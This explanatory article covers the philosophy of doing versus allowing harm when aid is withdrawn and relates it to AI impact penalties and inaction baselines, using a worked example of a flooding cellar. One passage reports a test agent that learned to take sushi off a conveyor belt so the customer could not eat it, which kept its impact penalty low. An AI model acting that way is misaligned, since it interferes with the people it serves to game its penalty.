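# Withdrawing ongoing aid or protection: doing or allowing harm, and how AI impact baselines score it

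## What are doing and allowing harm, and what is an impact baseline?

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing harm. An agent does harm when it brings the harm about, and allows harm when it fails to prevent harm it could have prevented. Withdrawing aid is hard to classify. When a doctor switches off a respirator, the doctor acts but the disease kills the patient, and philosophers disagree about whether the doctor did the harm or allowed it.

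Researchers who design artificial agents have run into the same difficulty. Some subtract an impact penalty from an agent's reward, in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. They measure this change against a baseline, usually the world as it would be if the agent did nothing. For an agent that has been keeping someone safe, "doing nothing" could mean either never having helped or ceasing to help now.

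### Why doing harm is harder to justify

Fiona Woollard illustrates the distinction with a mountain rescue in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. A rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees Charlie trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The two men will die if she stops to free him, so it seems permissible for her to drive on. Now suppose the boulder is blocking her road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it onto Charlie, whom somebody would otherwise rescue. One man dies and two live in both cases, but pushing the boulder seems wrong.

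The doctrine of doing and allowing explains the contrast by holding that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. On this view, saving two lives justifies leaving one man to his fate but not crushing him. Ordinary moral thinking seems to include a rule like this. The philosopher Philippa Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die*, points out that we do not think buying a winter coat with money meant for charity is as bad as murdering someone for the price of the coat. Woollard adds that without the doctrine, morality would either permit us to kill to protect our own projects or require us to sacrifice constantly to save strangers. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its outcomes, still reject the doctrine.

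James Rachels attacked the doctrine in 1975 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that this misreads the doctrine, which concerns how strong a justification one needs and implies little about how bad unjustified conduct is. He compared the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep out other citizens. The police can get a justification for entering far more easily, but when they break in without one, they act at least as badly as a burglar. Smith and Jones both lack a justification, so comparing them cannot show how strong a justification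 each would have needed. Quinn's reply removes most of the objection's force but does not establish the doctrine.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is easy to confuse with whether the harm was intended or how certain it was. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed her without intending to, while a man who watches a child drown for an inheritance has allowed a death he wanted. Similarly, a poisoner whose victim dies has killed him even if the dose had a one-in-five chance of failing, while the only person able to water a houseplant merely allows its death by leaving it dry, even though the plant is certain to die.

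### Action and inaction

An agent can do harm by failing to act, so the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not the same as the distinction between acting and not acting. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, gives the example of an actor who fails to turn up for a performance. He generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

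Jonathan Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980) describes what seems to be the opposite case, in which someone allows harm by acting. Bennett imagines that he has given his accountant full power of attorney, and learns that the accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of Bennett's income to pay for a well in a poor village. Bennett phones and tells him not to. The village goes without its well because Bennett made a phone call, but morally the call looks no different from never having sent the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a version of the case, in which a donor cancels a direct debit, as a possible example of allowing harm by action, but notes that philosophers dispute how to classify both this case and Foot's actor.

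Bennett did not describe the phone call as allowing. He distrusted the word because people's use of it often depends on moral judgments they have already made. For example, whether we say that someone killed a houseplant or let it die depends largely on whether watering it was that person's job. He wanted a distinction that anyone could make before doing any moral thinking, so he counted the ways a person could move his body. Only a few of the movements open to Bennett would stop the accountant, so if Bennett stops him, the village suffers because of what Bennett did. If Bennett is handling his own money and fails to send it, nearly all the movements open to him would have the same result, so the village suffers because of what he did not do. Since the two cases seem morally alike, Bennett took them as evidence that the difference between acting and not acting does not matter morally in itself.

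Bennett also anticipated the objection that in both cases the man is just not giving his money to the village, and that the telephone is a detail. He admitted that this view is intuitively natural, but he could find no way of drawing the line there without relying on moral judgments about whose money it is and what the man may do with it. Much of the disagreement about withdrawn aid is about whether relying on such judgments is a defect.

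Foot thought the physical details of how treatment is withdrawn mattered little. In her later essay, she observes that switching off a respirator may count as killing in ordinary speech and yet be morally indistinguishable from allowing someone to die. She then imagines a respirator that has to be turned on again each morning. A doctor could withdraw treatment by not turning it on, and Foot held that the moral problems would be the same as they are now.

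### Why withdrawn aid is hard to place

Bennett illustrates the difficulty with several versions of a story in which a vehicle goes over a cliff. If John pushed the vehicle to start it rolling, he did the damage. If it was already rolling and he failed to put a rock in its way, he allowed the damage. But suppose it was already rolling and John kicked away a rock that would have stopped it. John acted, and the vehicle would not have gone over if he had kept still. However, he never touched the vehicle, and he did not start the motion that carried it over the edge. Bennett groups the kick with the push, though he concedes that most people would say John "let" the vehicle go.

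A barrier is anything that holds back a harm in this way, such as a rock, a safety net, a respirator or a floodgate. Withdrawing aid often means removing a barrier. Foot, on the usual reading, counts every such removal as allowing harm, while Quinn's theory seems to count every one as doing harm. Neither verdict seems right in all cases. A doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five new arrivals seems to let that patient die, but an enemy who pulls away a net from under a falling man seems to kill him.

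One way to distinguish doing from allowing harm is to consider what would have happened without the agent. Under Shelly Kagan's test, we ask whether the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Under Alan Donagan's, we ask whether the harm would still have happened had the agent abstained from intervening, as if asleep or in a trance. If the harm would have happened anyway, the agent merely allowed it. These tests work well on simple cases but can fail on contrived ones. Kagan gives the example of a king who refuses food to his spendthrift younger brother, who then starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne, so Kagan's test wrongly implies that the king killed him. Frances Howard-Snyder describes an assassin who shoots his victim while a colleague stands ready to fire if he hesitates. The assassin kills the victim, but the tests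 imply that he merely allowed the death, because the victim would have died anyway. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* traces this second kind of failure to an assumption built into all such tests, that an agent who does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether it occurs.

Impact penalties are based on this kind of comparison, between what happened and what would have happened without the agent. How far the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to machines is not settled. Frances Kamm has argued that reasons based on the victim's standing apply whether the agent is a person or a machine, but that reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences.

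### A reward with a charge for impact

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent observes the state of its environment, sₜ, at each time step t and takes an action, aₜ. It then receives a reward, r(sₜ, aₜ), a number the designers have chosen to express how well the task is going. Over many trials, the agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time.

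An agent rewarded only for its task has no reason to avoid damaging anything else. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that a powerful AI built to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet. Since nobody can list every such disaster in advance, they propose penalising impact in general. Their AI would maximise U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task, R measures how far the AI has changed the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They measure that change against a baseline, which is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on.

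Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the idea as a charge that the agent pays at every step. Its total reward becomes

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the ordinary task reward. In the second, sₜ₊₁ is the state that the agent's action leads to, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same time step. The baseline state is usually hypothetical and has to be computed from a model of the environment. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. A loss-only measure counts only what is worse or missing compared with the baseline. Relative reachability, the measure in the paper's title, is loss-only. It averages, over all possible states, how much harder each has become to reach, and ignores any that have become easier. A symmetric measure counts differences in both directions.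 *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) penalizes the agent for any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue a set of other goals.

The remaining parameter, β, sets the weight of impact relative to the value of the task. Krakovna and colleagues say it should be high enough that an agent crossing a room won't walk through a vase to save a moment, but low enough that an agent making an omelette will still break eggs.

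Using the agent's starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to reach a goal square, and could do so just as quickly without touching the dish. With this baseline, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt under both relative reachability and the measure of Turner and colleagues, because letting the customer eat it would have been an irreversible change.

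To avoid this, designers compare the actual state with one in which the agent is passive and the rest of the world carries on. They define passivity using the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues specify that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. During a no-op, the belt keeps moving, other people go about their business, and any machine that can run without the agent keeps running. This is close in spirit to Donagan's agent in a trance.

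The initial inaction baseline, which many papers call the inaction baseline, compares the actual state with the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual state with the state that would exist if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its last one.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, and that nobody uses it to judge how well the agent has performed. It does not describe how things ought to be. Impact baselines are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline for an agent meant to anticipate the harm its actions would cause. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends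 the penalty of Turner and colleagues, replacing its fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs.

### A cellar that floods

We can compare the baselines with the moral verdicts using a single example. A cellar lies below the water table and floods immediately if nothing protects it. In each variant, something is keeping the water out, and an AI agent ends that protection.

1. The agent took up a hand pump of its own accord, and must work the pump at every time step.
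2. The agent installed a floodgate and gave it to the householder. The gate needs no further effort from anyone.
3. The floodgate was there before the agent arrived.
4. A person was working a hand pump. The agent took over, and the person, who would otherwise have carried on, left.
5. The agent set up a powered pump, which runs on the agent's own electricity until somebody switches it off.

With either hand pump, the agent stops by letting go of the handle, so stopping is a no-op. To stop in the floodgate and powered pump cases, it has to act, by opening the gate or flipping the switch.

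The weight β is 1 in every case. The deviation measure counts a flood as 1 if the cellar is flooded in the actual state and dry in the baseline state. A symmetric measure also counts 1 if the cellar is dry in the actual state and flooded in the baseline state. Stopping adds 0.2 to the agent's task reward. This represents the effort saved with the hand pumps, the electricity saved with the powered pump, and whatever use the agent has for an open gate with the floodgates. At the step when it stops, the agent therefore receives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 if the penalty includes the flood, and 0.2 if it does not.

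## Is withdrawing aid always a doing, or always an allowing?

Aid can end without anyone removing anything. Warren Quinn imagined a man who has always fired up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. He never promised to do this, but he intends to continue. Then an emergency threatens five friends who live far away, and he can save them only by leaving at once. He goes, the furnace burns out, and the neighbour freezes to death.

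Quinn thought the man clearly allows this death rather than bringing it about, and that the case was a problem for Philippa Foot's account. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot proposes identifying the sequence of events that led to a death and asking who started it. Someone who poisons another person's drink starts a fatal sequence, while someone who lets another person die allows a sequence to continue that he did not start. Philosophers often take this to mean that an agent allows a death only if the threat already exists when he makes his choice. But the neighbour was warm until the man left, and was not in danger in any familiar sense. If he was in danger, Quinn added, part of the danger was that the man might fail to come.

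*Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard, 2008) defends Foot's approach. It cites a reply by Samuel Rickless, who thinks that, on a common-sense view, the neighbour did face a threat, because the weather was getting worse, he was vulnerable to cold, and he could not fire up the furnace himself. On this view, the man had been holding the threat off.

The timing of the threat should not matter. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard points out that the rescue worker who drives past Charlie merely allows his death, whether the boulder is already rolling as she passes or starts rolling hours later. Whether she does or allows harm depends on whether her behaviour is part of the sequence that kills him.

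Foot herself seems to have made a mistake on this point. She discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a dangerously ill person who can survive only while hooked up to somebody else's body, without that other person's consent. Foot holds that anyone who detached himself would be letting a fatal sequence take its course. She argues that abortion starts a new fatal sequence, because the fetus was not in jeopardy and merely depended on its mother, as children depend on their parents for food. Quinn's neighbour was also dependent without being in jeopardy. Woollard objects that if an abortion only withdrew support, it would make no difference that the fetus had been safe beforehand.

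Without the requirement of an earlier threat, Foot's account needs another reason for saying that the man's behaviour was not part of the fatal sequence, since the neighbour would have lived if the man had stayed. Quinn saw that Foot could stipulate that any death arising from a failure to help continues an earlier sequence. But her distinction would then depend on the notion of inaction, and she had wanted to draw it without that notion.

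### Five cases of removing a barrier

Quinn and Foot can agree that the man with the furnace allows harm, but their accounts differ when somebody actively removes a barrier. Philosophers have tested both accounts on the following cases. The first four come from the debate around Jeff McMahan's 1993 article on withdrawing aid.

- Burning Building (enemy): A person jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter quickly places a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The person's enemy then takes the net away, and the person hits the ground and dies.
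- Burning Building (firefighter): The firefighter who placed the net moves it to another building, where two other people need it to break their fall.
- Hospital: A doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator. Five more patients arrive, and all of them will die unless they can use it. The doctor unplugs the first patient, who dies, and saves the five.
- Impoverished Village: In McMahan's version of Bennett's story about the accountant, the money would save the villagers' lives, and the client still phones to stop it.
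- Gallows: An innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose around his neck. Somebody pulls the lever, the trapdoor opens, and the noose kills him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hospital and Impoverished Village as seemingly clear cases of merely allowing harm, and Gallows and the enemy's removal of the net as seemingly clear cases of doing harm. McMahan held that the firefighter also merely allows harm.

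### Treating every removal as a doing

Quinn holds that an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. One contribution is more direct than a second if the second helps explain the harm only by explaining the first. The man with the furnace acts when he sets off to save his friends, but this helps explain the death only by explaining why he did not refuel the furnace. His most direct contribution is therefore an inaction, so he allows the death.

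Quinn thought that you can sometimes do harm by failing to act. Suppose you are on a train, heading towards some drowning people you want to save, when you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't, because you want it to take you to the people drowning. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, since the train is acting as your agent. In his view, you would not have killed anyone if you had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

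Quinn worked out no exception in the opposite direction, for actions that merely allow harm. On his account, the enemy who takes away the net and the executioner who pulls the lever both do harm, which seems right. But moving the net, unplugging the patient and phoning the accountant are also actions, so the firefighter, the doctor and the client do harm as well. Quinn suggested that "special amendments" might make room for cases of active withdrawal, but as *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* notes, he never explained them. It is hard to see how he could have explained them without going outside his account, because the enemy and the firefighter do much the same thing to the same net. Any amendment that treated them differently would have to depend on something besides the act of removing the net, such as who put it there.

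Bennett reaches the same classification by looking for the weakest fact about a person's conduct that guarantees the result, given the circumstances. In his story of the vehicle and the cliff, it can be enough to know that John did not put a rock in the way. When a rock is already there, no negative fact about John guarantees that the vehicle will go over, and we need to know that he kicked the rock away. Bennett knew that people call pulling the plug on a respirator letting someone die, because they picture the death as straining to happen and the plug-puller as removing an obstacle. He could find nothing real behind this picture that deserved a place in his moral thinking, though he admitted that someone might yet show him what was there.

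*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (Persson and Savulescu, 2005) defends a similar view. Persson and Savulescu hold that you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision about it. Suppose you have connected a dying man to your body to keep him alive, and then disconnect yourself. Without your decision he would have stayed connected and lived, so on their view you have caused his death. They also point out that someone who leaves life support running lets the patient live. If switching it off were letting the patient die, the person at the switch would be letting something happen whatever he did, which they find peculiar. They suspect that McMahan classifies such withdrawals as letting die because he thinks them permissible.

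The argument about the switch works best for aid that runs by itself. Someone working a hand pump is keeping the cellar dry. It would be odd to say that he is letting it stay dry, but not odd to say that he lets it flood when he stops. Persson and Savulescu's definition gives the same result, since a person who made no decision would not be pumping. So the AI agent in the cellar example lets the cellar flood if it releases its hand pump, but causes the flood if it switches off its own powered pump. The two cases differ only in the machinery, since in both the agent stops providing help from its own resources.

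Bennett, Persson and Savulescu can accept these verdicts with little difficulty, because none of them thinks that doing harm is in itself harder to justify than allowing it. They can count the client's phone call as doing harm without thinking it worse for that reason. Persson and Savulescu call it absurd to suppose that we may never withdraw aid that we were free not to give.

Quinn could not answer in this way, because he defended the doctrine. Foot observes that we may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply, and let a sixth who needs all of it die, but we may not cut up one patient to provide spare parts for five. If the doctor in Hospital kills the patient he unplugs, the case seems to be like the spare-parts case, and he should have let the five die. A defender of Quinn who replied that this killing is unusually well justified would have to explain why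 saving five lives justifies unplugging a patient but not cutting one up.

### Treating every removal as an allowing

Foot's full account describes four ways an agent can be related to a harmful sequence. An agent does harm by initiating a sequence or by sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped. Liu, in *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, gives the examples of setting a building on fire and adding gasoline to a fire that is about to go out. The other two relations are ways of allowing harm. An agent can enable a sequence by removing something that would have held it back, or forbear to prevent it by failing to step in.

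Foot originally wrote only of initiating, and later added sustaining. Woollard shows why she needed this addition with an example. A rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, and a man is trapped in one of the branches. Jones reaches through a hole and pushes the rock into that branch. Jones did not set the rock rolling, but he seems to bring about the man's death.

Foot explains the moral difference by distinguishing rights against interference from rights to goods or services, which people only sometimes have. Overriding the first kind usually takes a stronger justification than overriding the second. This fits Impoverished Village well, since the villagers have a right not to be attacked but apparently no right to a tenth of the client's income.

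On the usual reading of Foot, removing a barrier is always enabling. The table compares this reading's verdicts with Quinn's and with those that most participants in the debate start from.

| Case | Classified by the agent's act | Classified by the harmful sequence | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Burning Building (enemy) | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
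| Burning Building (firefighter) | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Hospital | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Impoverished Village | Doing | Allowing | Allowing |
| Gallows | Doing | Allowing | Doing |

Foot's account has fewer errors in the table, but they are worse. It implies that the enemy, or whoever pulls the lever of the gallows, merely allows a death, which few people would accept. Jonathan Schaffer's example is even more awkward for the account. In many guns, pulling the trigger disconnects the sear, a catch that holds back a spring, and the released spring then propels the bullet. If removing a barrier were always a way of allowing harm, shooting someone with such a gun would merely allow him to die.

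### Can malice explain the enemy?

Rickless (2011), in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm*, nonetheless argues that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. He defines enabling as withdrawing an obstacle that would have prevented an existing causal sequence from leading to foreseen harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how he handles the two difficult cases.

Rickless argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. To remove the distortion, he considers a firefighter who moves the net from under one person to save five others. The firefighter seems merely to allow the one to die. Rickless says the same of a passerby who moves the net for the same reason, although the passerby did not provide it. If Rickless is right, the enemy also merely allows a death, and we mistake this for killing because his motive makes it abominable.

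However, the passerby not only has a different motive from the enemy but also saves five people, and saving them might justify moving the net even if moving it counts as doing harm. A fairer test would keep both the motive and the number of lives the same.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* compares two cases in which a man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of a burning building. Everyone involved is a private citizen. In one case, he takes his own net from under a falling stranger, and in the other he takes the stranger's net. Woollard judges that he merely allows the stranger to die when he takes his own net, which is permissible, but does harm when he takes the stranger's, which is impermissible. He is trying to save his wife both times, so malice cannot explain the difference.

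Rickless could answer that taking the stranger's net is wrong because it is theft, and that theft does not turn an allowing into a doing. But if the stranger had a spare net, the man could surely take it to save Violet's life. Taking the net in use is much harder to justify only because it is keeping the stranger alive. Woollard's two cases may not prove that the man does harm when he takes the stranger's net, but they are strong evidence that removing a barrier is sometimes harder to justify than failing to provide one.

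*Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from other cases, including ones in which people act because they reasonably believe a barrier will stay in place. For example, a tightrope walker might set out because there is a net below. Removing the net seems worse than never having put it up, even if whoever removes it bears the walker no ill will.

Some withdrawals seem like killing even when the aid belongs to the person who withdraws it. Suppose a man pulls his own net from under someone who is already falling because he doesn't want the heat to damage its expensive frame. Woollard concedes that many people would call this murder, but not if he had refused to bring the net in the first place. She replies that the difference between action and inaction matters morally, in addition to the difference between doing and allowing. On her view the man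 allows the death by acting, which is why we are tempted to say that he kills. She can therefore still classify the case as allowing, but she concedes that Quinn's account captures something important.

### Is Gallows different?

Rickless agrees that whoever pulls the lever in Gallows does harm, but he doesn't attribute our reaction to the case to malice. He says that pulling the lever initiates the fatal sequence rather than enabling it, because nothing was threatening the man before the trapdoor opened. The same explanation would apply to Schaffer's gun, since nothing is on its way to the victim until somebody pulls the trigger.

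This is plausible on its own, but it fits badly with Rickless's reply to Quinn. Before his helper left, the neighbour was as safe as the man standing on the trapdoor. Rickless counted the cold and the neighbour's frailty as a threat that the helper had been counteracting. By the same reasoning, gravity and the noose were a threat to the man on the gallows that the trapdoor had been counteracting. Rickless might answer that the weather was getting worse while gravity was not, but a neighbour in a steady frost would also freeze once his furnace went out. Without a principle for deciding which background conditions count as threats, we can classify each case only by the intuition that the account was supposed to explain.

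Woollard prefers a different repair. She thinks Foot can treat some removals as sustaining a harmful sequence, which means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. The enemy kept the fall going when the net would have ended it harmlessly, but so did the firefighter who moved the net. Woollard acknowledges that Foot never explains how to tell sustaining from enabling, and Foot needs that distinction to separate the two cases.

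### Why philosophers began sorting the cases

Burning Building is hard for any uniform answer because its two versions differ so little. In both, someone takes a net from under a person who is already falling, and the person dies. An account that considers only the physical act, or only whether the fall had already begun, must treat the enemy and the firefighter alike. The cellar raises the same problem. If removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm, an agent that opens a floodgate it found in place merely allows the flood, just as it would by letting go of a pump it had chosen to operate.

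Philosophers who wanted to keep the common verdicts therefore looked at the barrier's history and who had a claim to it. McMahan asks who provided the aid, whether it can continue without the provider, and whether it has begun to work. Woollard asks whose barrier it is. Others place removals in a third category, separate from doing and allowing. These approaches can distinguish the enemy from the firefighter, but some rely on judgments about entitlement that Bennett had tried to keep out of the distinction.

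## Does it matter who provided the aid and whether it was complete?

Jeff McMahan distinguishes the firefighter who moves the net from the enemy who removes it by what each was doing beforehand. The firefighter stops their own rescue of the falling person, while the enemy, who was rescuing nobody, ends someone else's rescue.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looked for empirical criteria to distinguish killing from letting die when someone withdraws life-supporting aid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies three factors: whether the person who withdraws the aid also provided it, whether the aid is self-sustaining, and whether it is already operative. Withdrawing aid merely allows harm if and only if the person withdrawing it also provided it and the aid is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Otherwise, withdrawing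 it does harm.

McMahan (2002) argues in *The Ethics of Killing* that someone who withdraws aid he is still giving is simply failing to save the other person. An outsider who withdraws the same aid was not carrying out the rescue, so he is intervening to bring about a death that would not have happened without him.

### Changing one condition at a time

To isolate the first condition, McMahan adapts Thomson's story of a violinist with a kidney disease who depends on a woman's body to stay alive. If the woman disconnects herself, she lets him die. In McMahan's variant, she has agreed to stay connected until he recovers, but the violinist's enemy disconnects him. The disease kills the violinist in both cases, but McMahan thinks it absurd to say that the enemy merely lets him die.

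The enemy's malice might be affecting our judgment here, as Rickless argued about the enemy with the net. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* credit Tracy Isaacs with a similar objection in 1995. Woollard's pair of cases about the man saving his wife is a good reply to both objections.

The second condition distinguishes between two people who both undo their own work. In a case McMahan calls the Aborted Rescue, a swimmer is pulling a drowning man to shore when the man panics and claws at him, threatening to drown them both. The swimmer has to push him off and swim away. McMahan holds that the swimmer lets the man die, even though pushing him off takes strenuous action. If the swimmer had never gone to help, he would have let the man die, and it seems absurd that trying to help could make him a killer.

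In the Pipe Sealer case, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before toxic chemicals reach the local water supply. Years later he returns and removes the seal, and the chemicals kill someone. This worker also withdraws protection he provided, but McMahan denies that he merely lets the victim die. The seal required no further work from him, so the victim was no longer depending on him. McMahan compares him to a rescuer who brings a drowning man to the beach, then carries him back into the water and leaves him there.

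You can provide ongoing aid without ongoing effort. If you let someone use your life-support machine, McMahan thinks you let him die whether you unplug him or just fail to recharge the battery. It is enough that he survives on your resources, which include your body, possessions, money and influence. You don't even need to know that you are helping. Suppose the prow of your boat is gently pushing an unconscious man to shore. If you notice him and drop anchor to fish, you let him die. McMahan concedes that this broad notion of aid leaves large grey areas.

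The third condition is needed for the firefighter's net. The net stands up by itself, like the seal on the pipe, so under the first two conditions alone the firefighter might seem to kill the person he abandons. But the seal had been holding back the chemicals for years, and the net has not yet caught anyone, because the person is still falling. The money in Impoverished Village is also aid that has not yet arrived, because the accountant has not sent it.

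The verdict changes if the net has already caught someone. Suppose a firefighter hangs a net belonging to the building's owner over a deep pit, and it catches a man. The firefighter then cuts the net down, and the man falls to his death. The aid was self-sustaining and operative, so on McMahan's conditions the firefighter kills him.

The same conditions apply to the cellar. If the AI agent lets go of a hand pump that it chose to operate, it allows the flood, because it provided the aid and had to keep providing it. If it opens the floodgate that it installed and gave to the householder, it does harm, for the same reason as removing the seal. Opening the floodgate that it found in place also does harm, because the agent never provided that protection. Switching off the powered pump allows the flood, because the pump needs no effort from the agent but runs on the agent's electricity.

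### Acting on the provider's behalf

Suppose the woman supporting the violinist cannot reach the switch that would disconnect her and asks a doctor to flip it. The doctor did not provide the aid, so under the first condition he seems to kill the violinist, whereas she would only have let the violinist die if she had flipped the switch herself. McMahan calls this difference arbitrary. He adds that someone who removes aid to carry out the provider's decision counts as continuing what the provider was doing.

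The same goes for someone who takes over the provider's role. If one doctor connects a patient to a machine and the doctor on the next shift disconnects her, the second doctor lets her die, provided that the first would have let her die by disconnecting her for the same reason. This holds even if the second doctor took over because the first had died. Similarly, a firefighter can move a colleague's net to catch two other people without killing the person it was meant for.

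Frances Howard-Snyder objects to this extension in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. On McMahan's view, a second firefighter who moves the net because he wants the first person dead is acting on his own account and kills that person. Howard-Snyder replies that we should be able to tell doing from allowing without considering the agent's state of mind. She also finds McMahan's conditions messy and somewhat ad hoc.

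McMahan could answer that the firefighter's role matters here, not his feelings. A firefighter who moves the net because two other people need it is still doing his job, even if he hates the falling man, but one who moves it when nobody else needs it is not. This answer removes the appeal to motive, but it makes the classification depend on what the job authorises, which is not a plain physical fact.

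Howard-Snyder also suggests a simpler idea that might underlie the conditions. If someone writes a cheque that would save a life and then tears it up, we can look at the tearing alone, which may seem like killing. Or we can treat the writing and the tearing as one complex act, which seems no different from never having written the cheque. She thinks our choice of description depends partly on facts such as who performed the two acts, how far apart they were and whether the aid was self-sustaining. We could then ask what would have happened if the agent had been absent for the whole period. The choice of period also separates the initial inaction baseline from the stepwise one.

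This would explain why McMahan's conditions seem miscellaneous, but it would not replace them. If the worker had been absent from the factory throughout, the chemicals would have escaped after the earthquake. So if we consider the whole period together, he seems merely to have allowed harm by removing his seal. To conclude that he killed someone, we need a reason to consider the removal by itself, and McMahan's second condition provides one.

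### When the provider caused the need for aid

McMahan's 1993 statement of the account applies only to agents who are not causally responsible for the victim's need. The book considers an agent who is. At a party on a dock, a guest accidentally bumps a man who cannot swim into the water, then does not help him. McMahan holds that failing to help is in itself letting die, but that it also makes the earlier bump the act that killed the man. Anyone on the dock who can swim has a reason to dive in, but this guest has an additional one, because otherwise he will have caused a death.

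Someone who creates a threat, shields the victim from it and then stops is in the same position. Withdrawing the shield is letting the victim die, but it turns the earlier act of creating the threat into a killing.

Jason Hanna's cases suggest that letting your own earlier act become a killing falls somewhere between ordinary doing and ordinary allowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who drinks from it every afternoon. If she has to choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, although in an ordinary choice between allowing one death and allowing five, she should save the five. Now suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can warn them only by driving over an unconscious person lying across a mountain road. That seems wrong,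 although someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one.

Causing the need for aid does not always have this effect. McMahan discusses a physician who saved an unconscious cellist with the only drug available. She knew that it would damage his kidneys ten years later and that he could then survive only by being connected to her. She caused his present need, but McMahan thinks this gives her no special reason to meet it, because the drug gave him ten more years of life. If a harmless drug had also been available, she would have a special reason to help. The drug she chose would still have been better for him than nothing, but worse than the one she should have given him. Whether giving him the drug will have harmed him therefore depends on what we compare it with.

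This matters for the cellar where a person was working the hand pump before the agent took over. Letting go of the handle in itself only allows harm. But when McMahan says that you let someone die by withdrawing your own life-support machine, he assumes that using it has not deprived the patient of another source of support. The householder has lost another source, because the person at the pump would have stayed if the agent had not taken over. So by letting go, the agent may turn its earlier takeover into an act that does harm.

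A similar problem arises when a tightrope walker sets out because there is a net below him. The net has not yet caught him, so whoever put it up seems merely to allow harm by taking it down. But putting it up helped bring him into danger, which may be why removing it seems so much worse than never having provided it.

### A test that ignores who provided the aid

Like McMahan, Persson and Savulescu aim to classify conduct without first deciding whether it is wrong. They agree with him, for example, that parents who leave their baby to starve let it die rather than kill it, though letting your own child die can be as bad as killing. McMahan thinks people often say "kill" in this case because they want to condemn the parents as strongly as possible.

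The full version of their test, in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, has four parts. You let something happen if:

- it will happen unless someone changes how things are,
- you know that you could prevent it by causing some change,
- you decide not to cause any such change, and
- it happens because of that decision.

The parents meet all four conditions, but someone who disconnects a patient does not, so he causes the death whether or not he provided the aid. Persson and Savulescu don't say that he "kills" the patient, because they reserve that word for whoever or whatever produces the cause of death, which here is the disease.

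In the cellar, this test and McMahan's account agree about four of the five ways of stopping. They disagree only about the powered pump.

Persson and Savulescu's main objection is about this disagreement. McMahan says that aid is still in progress if the victim depends on "resources that properly belong to the Provider". Persson and Savulescu take these to be resources that the provider may rightfully use as he likes. They suspect that McMahan has included permissibility in the definition, which is the mistake he found in people who say that the parents kill their baby. This would also make his account useless for defending the doctrine of doing and allowing. If a withdrawal counts as letting die because it is permissible, we cannot then say that it is permissible because it is letting die.

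McMahan can partly answer this by separating whether something belongs to you from whether you may withdraw it. If parents take their own food away from their child, he can say that they let the child die and that what they did was terrible. Classifying a withdrawal as letting die therefore does not settle whether it is permissible, so his account is not circular in the way that Persson and Savulescu fear.

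But they are right that "properly belong" is not an empirical criterion. Suppose the agent runs its powered pump on electricity stolen from a neighbour. The pump works the same way, but it no longer draws on resources that properly belong to the agent. On McMahan's wording, switching it off might do harm instead of allowing it. The objection has less force against the Aborted Rescue, because the swimmer supplies the aid with his own muscles, and we can see that without a theory of property.

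### Cases against McMahan's account

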